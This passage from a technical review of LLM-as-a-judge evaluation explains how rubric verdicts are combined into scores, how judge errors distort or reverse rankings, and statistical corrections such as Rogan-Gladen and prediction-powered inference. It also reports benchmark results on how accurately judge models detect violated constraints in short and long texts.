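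For each requirement, the judge picks the path that best matches the report and applies only the items on that path. In the example above, the expected answer would be $800,000 on one path and $750,000 on the other. Where a method leads to a definite number, the experts check that number with a program. For valid methods they didn't list, the rubric has looser criteria about whether the approach is sound. Lei and colleagues also sampled outputs from five models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every approach those models used.

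The rubric score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. Accuracy accounts for 66% of the points, insight for 20% and completeness for 14%. The judge grades readability, analytical depth and charts differently, by comparing the report with five baseline reports and deciding whether it is better, the same or worse:

comparison score = max(0, better − worse) ÷ (better + same + worse)

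A report that beats three baselines, matches one and loses to one scores (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. A report that beats two and loses to three scores zero, as does one that loses to all five, so the comparison score can't distinguish slightly weak reports from terrible ones. The final score is a weighted average of the rubric and comparison scores. Lei and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and human experts.

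Listing every valid path takes a lot of expert work, with at least three annotators for each question. Other benchmarks rely more on the judge's overall impression. In *T2R-bench* (2025), which covers reports based on industrial tables, the judge scores each quality from 0 to 10 and gives a reason. *DR³-Eval* (2026) uses a checklist with yes-or-no verdicts to test whether a research report meets the request, and a separate rubric-based score for its depth and logic.

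Tan and Guo compared their question-based method with direct scoring by a GPT judge. They used 20 reports, some by GPT-4 Turbo and some by Bing, and had people and automatic methods vote repeatedly on which were better. The second column shows how often a method's votes matched the human majority. The third shows how often two votes by the same method agreed or, in the last row, how often votes by two different people agreed.

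| Method | Matched the human majority | Votes agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Answering expert-written questions from the text | 63.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT judge scoring one report at a time | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT judge scoring several reports together | 36.7% | 51.2% |
| People | – | 52.2% |

The question-based method came closer to the human majority than either form of direct scoring. However, the sample was small, the GPT judges are now several generations old, and the people agreed with one another only about half the time, so their majority vote is a weak standard for any judge. The question-based method was highly consistent partly because the experts had already decided what a good report must contain before the evaluator read one.

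## Combining verdicts into a score

Once a judge has decided every item, researchers have to combine the verdicts into a score. Different rules for doing this can give the same report very different scores, and the judge's mistakes distort some of those scores more than others.

### One set of verdicts, several rules

Suppose a sales report has to answer 20 questions. It attempts 18 and gets 6 right, so its coverage rate is 0.9 and its correctness rate, taken over all 20 questions, is 0.3.

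| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Weighted share: four main questions count triple, and the report gets two of them right | (2 × 3 + 4) ÷ 28 | 36% |
| All-or-nothing | Some answers are wrong or missing | 0% |
| Average of coverage and correctness | (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 | 60% |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and correctness | 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) | 45% |
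| Half a point off for each wrong answer | (6 − 12 × 0.5) ÷ 20 | 0% |

Xiao and colleagues use the harmonic mean so that a good result in one area can't make up for a poor one in another. This mostly works. Perfect coverage would raise the report's score only from 45% to 46%, while raising correctness from 0.3 to 0.4 would bring it to 55%. With a plain average, either improvement would add 5 points.

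The harmonic mean also depends on whether rates are averaged across reports before or after they are combined. Suppose two reports each have a coverage rate of 0.9, but their correctness rates are 0 and 0.6. Averaging each rate across the reports and then taking the harmonic mean gives 0.45, while averaging the two reports' harmonic means gives 0.36.

Taking points off for errors makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than none. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives a response one point for meeting most types of criterion, half a point for partly meeting them, nothing for an omission and minus half a point for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 ÷ 7, or 35.7%. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3%. The sales report scores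 zero under a similar rule, but would have scored 30% if it had left out its 12 wrong answers.

Weights matter most when a text does well on some kinds of item and badly on others. The sales report's weighted share would be 50% if its six correct answers covered all four main questions, and 21% if they covered none. However, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied several weighting schemes to the same verdicts and found no consistent improvement from any of them.

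*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of score for models that search for financial information. The benchmark has 123 tasks with 701 criteria in total, and experts divided 100 points among each task's criteria. The table shows four of the 15 models.

| Model | Share of criteria met | Weighted share | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 69.1% |
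| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 85.9% | 71.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.3% | 80.6% | 61.0% |

Claude Opus 5 leads on the first two measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the third by three tasks. The benchmark counts tasks with no valid output as failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol had six of these while Claude Opus 5 had one. If they were left out, GPT-5.6 Sol would also lead on the weighted share, by 90.3% to 88.3%, but the tasks it didn't complete may have been unusually hard.

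Kimi-K3's lead over GLM-5.3 almost disappears in the weighted share. One reason could be that the plain share pools all the criteria, so a task with ten criteria counts twice as much as a task with five. The weighted share gives every task 100 points. *LifeSearch* (2026) also weights tasks equally, by calculating a weighted share for each task and averaging the results.

### How judge errors change a score

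A judge can reject an item that the text meets or accept one that it violates. Let p be the true share of items met, s the chance that the judge accepts an item the text meets, and c the chance that it catches a violation. The judge correctly accepts a share ps of all items and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)(1 − c). Together these make up the score:

observed share = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

If a text meets 60 of 100 items, a judge with s = 0.95 and c = 0.60 accepts 57 of those 60 and misses 16 of the 40 violations, so the text appears to meet 73 items. A text that meets 80 items appears to meet 76 + 8 = 84, so the measured gap between the two texts is 11 points instead of 20.

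The formula can also be written as:

observed share = (1 − c) + p(s + c − 1)

For this judge, that is 0.40 + 0.55p. A text that meets none of its constraints scores 40%, one that meets them all scores 95%, and the gap between any two texts shrinks to 55% of its true size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed share is too high when the true share is below (1 − c) ÷ (2 − s − c), which is 89% here, and too low when it is above.

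Testing more texts doesn't remove this distortion. When Xiao and colleagues tested one model on different numbers of samples, its total score changed little beyond 100 samples. That is evidence that the random error is small, but a judge that misses 40% of violations will inflate a low score at any sample size.

Judge errors can distort the harmonic mean more than the average. If the judge had these error rates for both coverage and correctness, the sales report's measured rates would be 0.90 and 0.57. Its average would rise from 60% to 73%, and the harmonic mean from 45% to 69%. With all-or-nothing scoring, judge errors instead make good texts score too low. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a perfect text with 20 items passes only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while a text with a single violation still passes 15% of the time.

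### When errors reverse a ranking

If the judge has the same error rates for every model's texts, and s + c is greater than 1, the scores keep their true order apart from chance. Different error rates can reverse it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of items met | 80% | 70% |
| Judge accepts items that are met (s) | 95% | 95% |
| Judge catches violations (c) | 80% | 40% |
| Observed share | 80% | 84.5% |

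This could happen if model A tends to skip questions, which the judge detects, while model B gives plausible wrong answers. Model B overtakes model A once the judge detects fewer than 55% of model B's violations.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that two judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order. The judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For one of the judges, Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

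### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true share:

p = (observed share + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

An observed share of 0.73 becomes (0.73 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges:

1. The judge grades all n items, which gives the observed share, o.
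2. People label a separate sample of items, and the judge grades these too.
3. The researchers estimate s from the m₁ items that people marked as met, and c from the m₀ items that people marked as violations.
4. They put these values into the formula and replace any result below 0 or above 1 with that limit.
5. They calculate a confidence interval from the variance, with small adjustments for small samples:

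variance = [o(1 − o) ÷ n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + p²s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from uncertainty in the observed share, in c and in s. Dividing by (s + c − 1)² more than triples the variance for the judge in the example. If s + c − 1 were 0.1, the division would multiply the variance by 100.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected score there is zero, so the interval has no lower half. For the judge above and a true share of 60%, an interval that narrow requires about 630 randomly chosen labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of items. People could get the same precision by labelling about 370 items without the judge.

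The correction is therefore worthwhile only with a fairly good judge. If s and c are equal, the formulas imply that both must exceed about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than one from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

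The correction also works only for averages. It can't identify which verdicts are wrong, and if this judge accepts all 20 items in a single report, the formula gives 109%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a 2023 method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects the judge's score without estimating s and c. It measures how far the judge overrates or underrates a labelled sample on average, then subtracts that error from the judge's score on the other items.

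Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen items and mark 120 as met (60%), while the judge marks 146 of the same 200 as met (73%). The judge's rate is 13 points too high. If the judge marks 75% of the other 1,800 items as met, the PPI estimate is 75 − 13 = 62%.

A later version, PPI++, controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on unlabelled items − judge's share on labelled items)

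Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest variance. Here that λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 60 + 0.6 × 2 = 61.2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on s and c. The table applies the variance formulas to 200 labelled and 1,800 unlabelled items, with a true share of 60% and the same judge as before.

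| Method | Expected estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | 73% | ± 1.9 points |
| Correction based on s and c | 60% | ± 9.6 points |
| Human labels only | 60% | ± 6.8 points |
| PPI | 60% | ± 6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ± 5.6 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but the interval doesn't include the true share. PPI++ makes the 200 labels about as informative as 300 labels without a judge, a useful but modest gain.

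PPI needs labels from the same kind of texts as the ones it corrects. Suppose researchers reuse labels from a harder set, where the true share was 40% and the judge's estimate was 62%. Subtracting that 22-point error from an observed 73% gives 51% instead of the true 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction based on s and c because it stays valid when the true share changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't.

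But those error rates can differ between models, as they did in biology. Fiedler tested the effect of using the same s and c for both models. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
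| Same s and c for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate s and c for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

Sharing the error rates made the raw result worse in both subjects. In mathematics, the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, so a check for such a difference wouldn't have prevented the mistake. PPI++ did best overall, but it exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology, where the judge was very poor. Its main drawback is that every new model needs its own human labels.

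### Using and reporting a correction

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) turns PPI into a practical procedure. Researchers adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, then choose items at random for people to label. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, with 15 as the minimum. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones should be at least 0.4, and the judge isn't worth using if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example above has a squared correlation of 0.37.

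Scores need a correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected scores were most likely to show a false difference when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can look statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. The risk was lower for yes-or-no verdicts with high agreement, but one simulated judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

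In one simulated example, a chatbot developer adds rules for plainer, shorter writing, but the judge scores long answers too highly. On 60 conversations, its scores for the two versions are almost the same. The developer can correct for this bias without knowing about it, using 15 human labels for each version. After the correction, the plainer version leads by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true 1.5.

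Fiedler and Arawjo both provide reporting checklists. Between them, they ask researchers to publish:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and the method of correction
- the judge's exact version and prompt
- how many items people labelled, how the researchers chose them, and whether each model had its own sample
- the judge's error rates or its correlation with human labels
- confidence intervals, and which sources of uncertainty they include

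### Why items from one text are not independent

The intervals above assume that each item is separate evidence, but a single mistake can affect several items in the same text. In one task by Wang and colleagues, the model has to calculate Meta's advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising. A model that misreads one quarterly figure will usually get the annual total, the percentage and the final answer wrong too. It then fails four of the seven criteria and loses 60 of the 100 points.

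The overall results also suggest that failures cluster in the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 87.6% of the criteria, and tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If its failures were scattered at random, it would have met every criterion on about half the tasks, but it did so on 69%.

Judges can add to the clustering if their impression of one quality affects their scores for others, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in essay grading, although on two sets of essays it was weaker in the typical judge than in either human rater.

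The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + r(B − 1)

Here B is the number of items per text and r is the correlation between items in the same text. With 100 reports of 20 items each and r = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The 2,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 417 independent ones, and a confidence interval widens from ± 1.9 to ± 4.3 points.

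Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error increased by only 10%, so researchers need to measure the effect on their own data.

Clustering also affects the human-labelled sample. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies the design effect to measures of a classifier's accuracy, such as s and c. If r = 0.2, labelling all 20 items in each of ten reports provides about as much information as 42 independent labels. Labelling two items in each of 100 reports provides about as much as 167 would, but people have to read far more text.

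A simple solution is to calculate one score per text and base the interval on the variation between texts. To compare two models on the same tasks, Miller recommends subtracting their scores task by task, which removes some of the variation caused by hard and easy tasks. For a corrected score, researchers can use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole texts at random with replacement and recalculating the error rates and the score each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also resamples whole clusters.

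These methods need a reasonable number of texts, however many items each one contains. Ten reports with 200 items each are still a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail with small samples of clustered questions, and Arawjo found most bootstrap intervals too narrow with fewer than 100 data points.

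## How accurately judges detect violated constraints

Correcting a score for a judge's mistakes requires knowing how often the judge makes them. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this by comparing judges' verdicts on each constraint with human labels. In both, judges recognised met constraints far more reliably than violated ones.

### Accuracy when most constraints are met

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges on 141 instructions with 653 constraints. The instructions come from InFoBench, Qin and colleagues' collection of hand-written checklists, and from ComplexBench, which has longer instructions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses, because stronger models tend to meet nearly every constraint and leave few violations to detect.

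Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes" (met), "no" (violated or missing) or "partial". For example, one instruction required two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The annotators marked the sentence count and grammar as met and the ban on "e" as violated. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88.

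Some judges ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 11 set-ups. Accuracy ranged from 0.770 to 0.858, and macro-F1, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 0.441 to 0.637. The table shows six of these set-ups, along with a judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 |
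| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 |

The "always yes" row is calculated from the paper's label counts of 555 yes, 65 no and 33 partial. A judge that answered yes every time, without reading the responses, would be right on 555 of the 653 constraints, or 85.0%. Only three of the 11 set-ups did better, and the best of them was right on about five more constraints.

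The real judges were still more useful than one that always answers "yes", as their higher macro-F1 scores show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 14 fewer correct verdicts than "always yes" would have, so it must have wrongly marked down met constraints more often than it correctly answered "no" or "partial". The prompt's instruction to be strict may have contributed. But Sonnet also had the best macro-F1, so it would be more useful for finding violations than a judge with higher accuracy that rarely reports any.

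The accuracy of "always yes" also depends on the texts. It would be 92% on the easier InFoBench instructions, 87% on the harder ones and 76% on those from ComplexBench. A judge with 85% accuracy on each set would therefore do worse than "always yes" on both InFoBench sets and better on ComplexBench. Accuracy can mislead outside *MCJudgeBench* too. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues found that judges correctly rejected less than 25% of bad outputs, while the large share of good outputs inflated their accuracy.

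### Credit for partial compliance

The judges' F1 scores were high for "yes", lower for "no" and lowest by far for "partial". When the annotators had chosen "partial", most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial", giving full credit for incomplete work.

Some of this may reflect real ambiguity, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases are hard to label. All three annotators labelled a tenth of the instructions, which probably contained only three or four partial cases, so their high overall agreement is little evidence that people apply the "partial" label consistently.

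Judges make the same error when they can only answer yes or no. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, examined mistakes by strong judges on research reports and coding work. The two common mistakes were accepting fragmentary evidence as full compliance and adding requirements that the rubric item didn't contain, such as particular wording.

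On a checklist for a sales report, a judge might wrongly pass an answer that names the top representative but leaves out the revenue, or wrongly fail a complete answer because it says "best seller" instead of "top representative". Both mistakes can occur in the same report and partly cancel out in its score, so a plausible total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right.

### A larger test with more violations

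*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about violations because it contains many more of them, with about a quarter of the constraints violated. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses by 16 models. Two people judged each response independently, and an inspector resolved their disagreements. For instructions that came with checking programs, the programs supplied the labels.

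The benchmark also tests whether a judge can rank several responses to the same instruction. One response counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. The paper's example instruction requires a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters.

| Response | Eight words or more | Ten letters or fewer | Lists the letters |
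|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street", with a list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", with a list | Yes | No | Yes |
| "She sees bees at the tree", without a list | No | Yes | No |

The sentence about green trees is better than the other two. The sentence about the cat meets more constraints than the one about bees, but it fails the constraint on letters, which the one about bees meets, so the benchmark doesn't rank those two. This avoids deciding which constraint matters more.

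Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. Fourteen were general language models, which checked each response against its list of constraints. The other eight were reward models, trained specifically to score or compare responses, and made only overall judgments. The table shows four of the general models and a separate group of people who did the same checks.

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on violations | Ranking correlation (tau-b) |
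|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

All four models scored above 0.8 on met constraints, but their F1 on violated constraints ranged from 0.251 to 0.681. Human graders had a violation F1 of 0.744, so the task is hard for people too, and a score well below 1 may reflect that difficulty rather than careless judging.

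The two F1 scores and the share of violations allow a rough estimate of each judge's error rates. Gemini 3 Pro caught about 60% of violations, people about 68%, and Qwen2.5-72B about 17%. All three wrongly rejected 5% to 7% of the met constraints. These figures are approximate because the published F1 scores are averages over instructions. Gemini's estimated rates nearly match those of the imaginary judge used earlier to show how errors distort scores.

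### What this implies for LongWeave

Qwen2.5-72B, the weakest of the four models in the table, is also the main judge in *LongWeave*. If it made errors at the same rates there, the scores would be almost meaningless, because a text that met none of its constraints would score about 83% and one that met all of them about 93%.

The scores that Xiao and colleagues report rule this out. No model reached 36 on sales reports or news writing, so the judge must have rejected far more items than its record on *IF-RewardBench* would suggest. The low scores show that the judge behaves differently when it has a correct answer to compare with the text, though they don't prove that it rejected the right items.

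Giving a judge a correct answer probably also improves its accuracy, as it did when GPT-4 graded mathematics. The judges in *IF-RewardBench* had only the instruction, the response and the list of constraints, so they had to count the letters themselves to check a limit of ten different letters. A judge checking a biography in *LongWeave* only has to find a fact it has been given.

The violation F1 of 0.251 is therefore a poor estimate of Qwen's accuracy on biographies and sales reports. It is more worrying for news writing, where the judge must still interpret the style rules and where substitute judges gave very different scores. Human labels for a few hundred verdicts on each task would show how much the correct answers help the judge.

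### Which constraints are hardest to judge

Wen and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to compare how well judges did on different types of constraint. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the gold labels, and a judge can't raise it by always giving the more common answer.

Judges did best on numerical constraints, such as writing a 15-line poem, and on format constraints, such as using a particular file format. They did worst on style constraints, such as writing in the manner of magical realism, and on situation constraints, such as answering as Winston Churchill near the end of the Second World War. People also outperformed the judges most clearly on these two types. A line count has one right answer, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a response resembles Churchill closely enough.

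Conditions also make a constraint harder to judge. In one example from the benchmark, the response must describe a painting in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. For the *Mona Lisa*, the judge must work out that the description should be in Chinese. If it gets this wrong, it will mark a correct response as wrong.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 items and reports accuracy by item type for four of the judges. On average, these four were right on about 76% of items about a role or persona, 78% of items about format and structure, and 81% of items about style and tone. The persona result fits Wen and colleagues' finding on situations, but format was harder to judge than style, which differs from studies that found format easy.

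The way Pan and colleagues chose their items probably explains the difference. Four models judged every checklist, and the researchers discarded the items on which all four agreed. This would have removed most of the simple format checks and left the harder ones. The final labels also came mainly from agreement among models. When people checked a sample of 160 labels, they agreed with 85% of them, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

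Format was again the easiest category for judges on longer texts. When Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on research reports, 15 did better on format than on numbers, logic or facts. Even so, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking format constraints with programs and using judges only for constraints such as tone or audience.

Some constraints need both a program and a language model to check them. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles of no more than eight words each, where a program can count the words but may not be able to find the titles.

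### Why stronger writers are harder to judge

Judges ranked responses less accurately when a stronger model had written them. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because such responses are better and more alike. All the responses to an instruction came from the same model, so when a strong model wrote them, a judge might have to rank eight responses that differed on only one or two constraints.

Rare violations also make a judge's objections less trustworthy, even if its error rates stay the same. Consider a judge that catches 60% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of met constraints:

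| Violations per 100 constraints | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Violation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 3.75 | 80% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.75 | 39% | 0.47 |

With the better writer, most of the judge's objections are wrong. In practice, the judge's error rates may also get worse, because the remaining violations are probably subtle. The weak writer in *MCJudgeBench* may therefore have made the judges' task easier than it would be with the models that companies use today.

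If a benchmark reuses the same judge for years, the judge's false alarms make up a growing share of the failures it reports as the models being tested improve. Two excellent models could then differ more in how often the judge misjudges their texts than in how often they break a constraint.

Judges also ranked responses less accurately when the instructions had more constraints or came at the end of a conversation with at least four turns.

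### Checking a list or comparing responses

Wen and colleagues also had general models compare responses two at a time without a list of constraints. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and compared the resulting ranking with the human labels. The table gives the ranking correlation for each method.

| Judge and method | Single request | Conversation | System prompt | Average |
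|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, list | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparison | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, list | 0.359 | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, comparison | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, list | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.244 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, comparison | 0.052 | 0.097 | −0.003 | 0.048 |

Checking the list gave better rankings on average for every general model tested with both methods. Without a list, the judge has to identify the constraints and keep track of them all while comparing two texts. The reward models, which also had no list, did worse than most of the general models, and none had a correlation above 0.14.

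The advantage was less consistent for single requests, where Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked responses slightly better by comparing them than by using the list. The list helped these two models only with conversations and system prompts, where the judge also had to work out which earlier instructions still applied.

Conflicting instructions account for some of the judges' errors. In one example, the system prompt requires three bullet points but the user asks for five. The benchmark gives priority to the system prompt, but several judges preferred the response that obeyed the user. On a group of instructions with many such conflicts, most judges ranked the responses less accurately than chance. The human-checked list already specified which instruction took priority, so this result partly reflects the annotators' work rather than the judges' skill at checking.

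A long report written to one set of instructions is closer to the single requests, so these results give less reason to expect a checklist to improve rankings there, at least with a strong judge.

The judge can check a whole list in one request or each item in a separate request. Wen and colleagues used a single request. Pan and colleagues tried both and found that separate requests raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.9% to 77.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of met items that the judge accepts and the share of violated items that it rejects, so a judge that accepts every item scores 50%.

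The true benefit of separate requests may be smaller, because two of Pan and colleagues' choices favour them. They kept only items on which models had disagreed when judging whole checklists, and these tend to be items that are hard to judge that way. They then took many of their labels from models that judged each item separately.

### Results from newer judges and longer texts

The responses in *IF-RewardBench* average about 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 words, and the judges it tests date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies cover newer judges, and one covers much longer texts.

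Peng and colleagues tested judges on 1,615 items about research reports that average 7,100 tokens. Human annotators labelled every item, and 61% of the labels were negative, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' average of 94.5%. This comparison should have favoured the annotators, because their own labels helped to determine the gold labels. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.7% and GPT-5.4 91.4%.

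These results are much better than those in *IF-RewardBench*, and the larger share of violations explains only part of the difference. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally accurate on met and violated items, its violation F1 would be about 0.90 on a set with as few violations as *IF-RewardBench*, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.68.

The items were probably also easier to judge, because Peng and colleagues removed those that were ambiguous, depended on taste or combined several conditions. Many of the remaining items include the fact or figure that the report should contain, much like the correct answers in *LongWeave*. The judges also reasoned at length and considered one item per request. The study is therefore good evidence that a strong judge can check clear, specific items, but not that it can check every constraint a client might set.

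*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found lower accuracy with even newer models. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the faster and cheaper versions that developers often choose for grading. On yes-or-no items, they matched the human labels for 76% to 79% of verdicts on students' chemistry answers and 70% to 80% on chatbots' health advice. The judges received no examples or tuning. Some of the disagreement may also be due to the labels, since each chemistry label came from a teaching assistant.

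The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors made by Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading judges on research reports overlapped by an average of only 16%. This is still more than chance would produce, if the overlap is the share of two judges' combined errors that both of them made. The judges made so few errors that, by this measure, independent errors would overlap by only about 4%.

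Shared mistakes limit what researchers can learn by swapping one judge for another. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses by 14 models. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. The researchers recommend relying on the ranking more than on the scores. This is sensible, since averaging over more than 1,400 tasks removes much of the random error that makes it hard to rank a few responses to one instruction. But if all three judges overlook the same kind of violation, they can agree on a ranking that favours the models that commit it most often.

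## How judges perform on documents of thousands of words

Most benchmarks for judges use short answers. In seven earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the average text length ranges from 94 to 446 tokens. Their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,966 texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words. Most of it measures whether a judge agrees with experts' opinion of a whole document, which is a different skill from checking a list of constraints.

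### Six sets of long documents

LongJudgeBench combines five existing datasets with a new one, the research reports with their original layout.

| Documents | Number | Average tokens | What the experts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 200 | 18,013 | Scores for coverage, insight, following instructions and readability |
| Research reports, original layout | 640 | 10,131 | Scores for logical structure, presentation and freedom from bias |
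| Survey articles in computer science | 164 | 28,758 | Rankings of four surveys, for structure and for content |
| Creative writing | 526 | 3,509 | Which of two texts is better |
| Long reasoning | 316 | 3,053 | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Medical reviews | 120 | 4,764 | Which of two reviews has more insight |

These make 1,944 test cases, in which each pairwise comparison appears twice, once in each order. For long reasoning, accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the experts'. For everything else, it is the share of pairs that the judge ranks the same way as the experts. When a judge scores reports one at a time, the researchers rank each pair by those scores.

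Chen and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They ran each of these eight judges with no aid, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both, for a total of 32 set-ups. The best set-up, Qwen3-Max with references, had an average accuracy of 0.674. The mean over all 32 was 0.564, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing on pairs without ties, and only 12 set-ups exceeded 0.6.

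A model's general ability predicted its accuracy poorly. With no aid, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.46, while Qwen3-32B, an older model that anyone can download, averaged 0.55 without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average over the four ways of judging from 0.58 to 0.53. The benchmark doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Scores below one half
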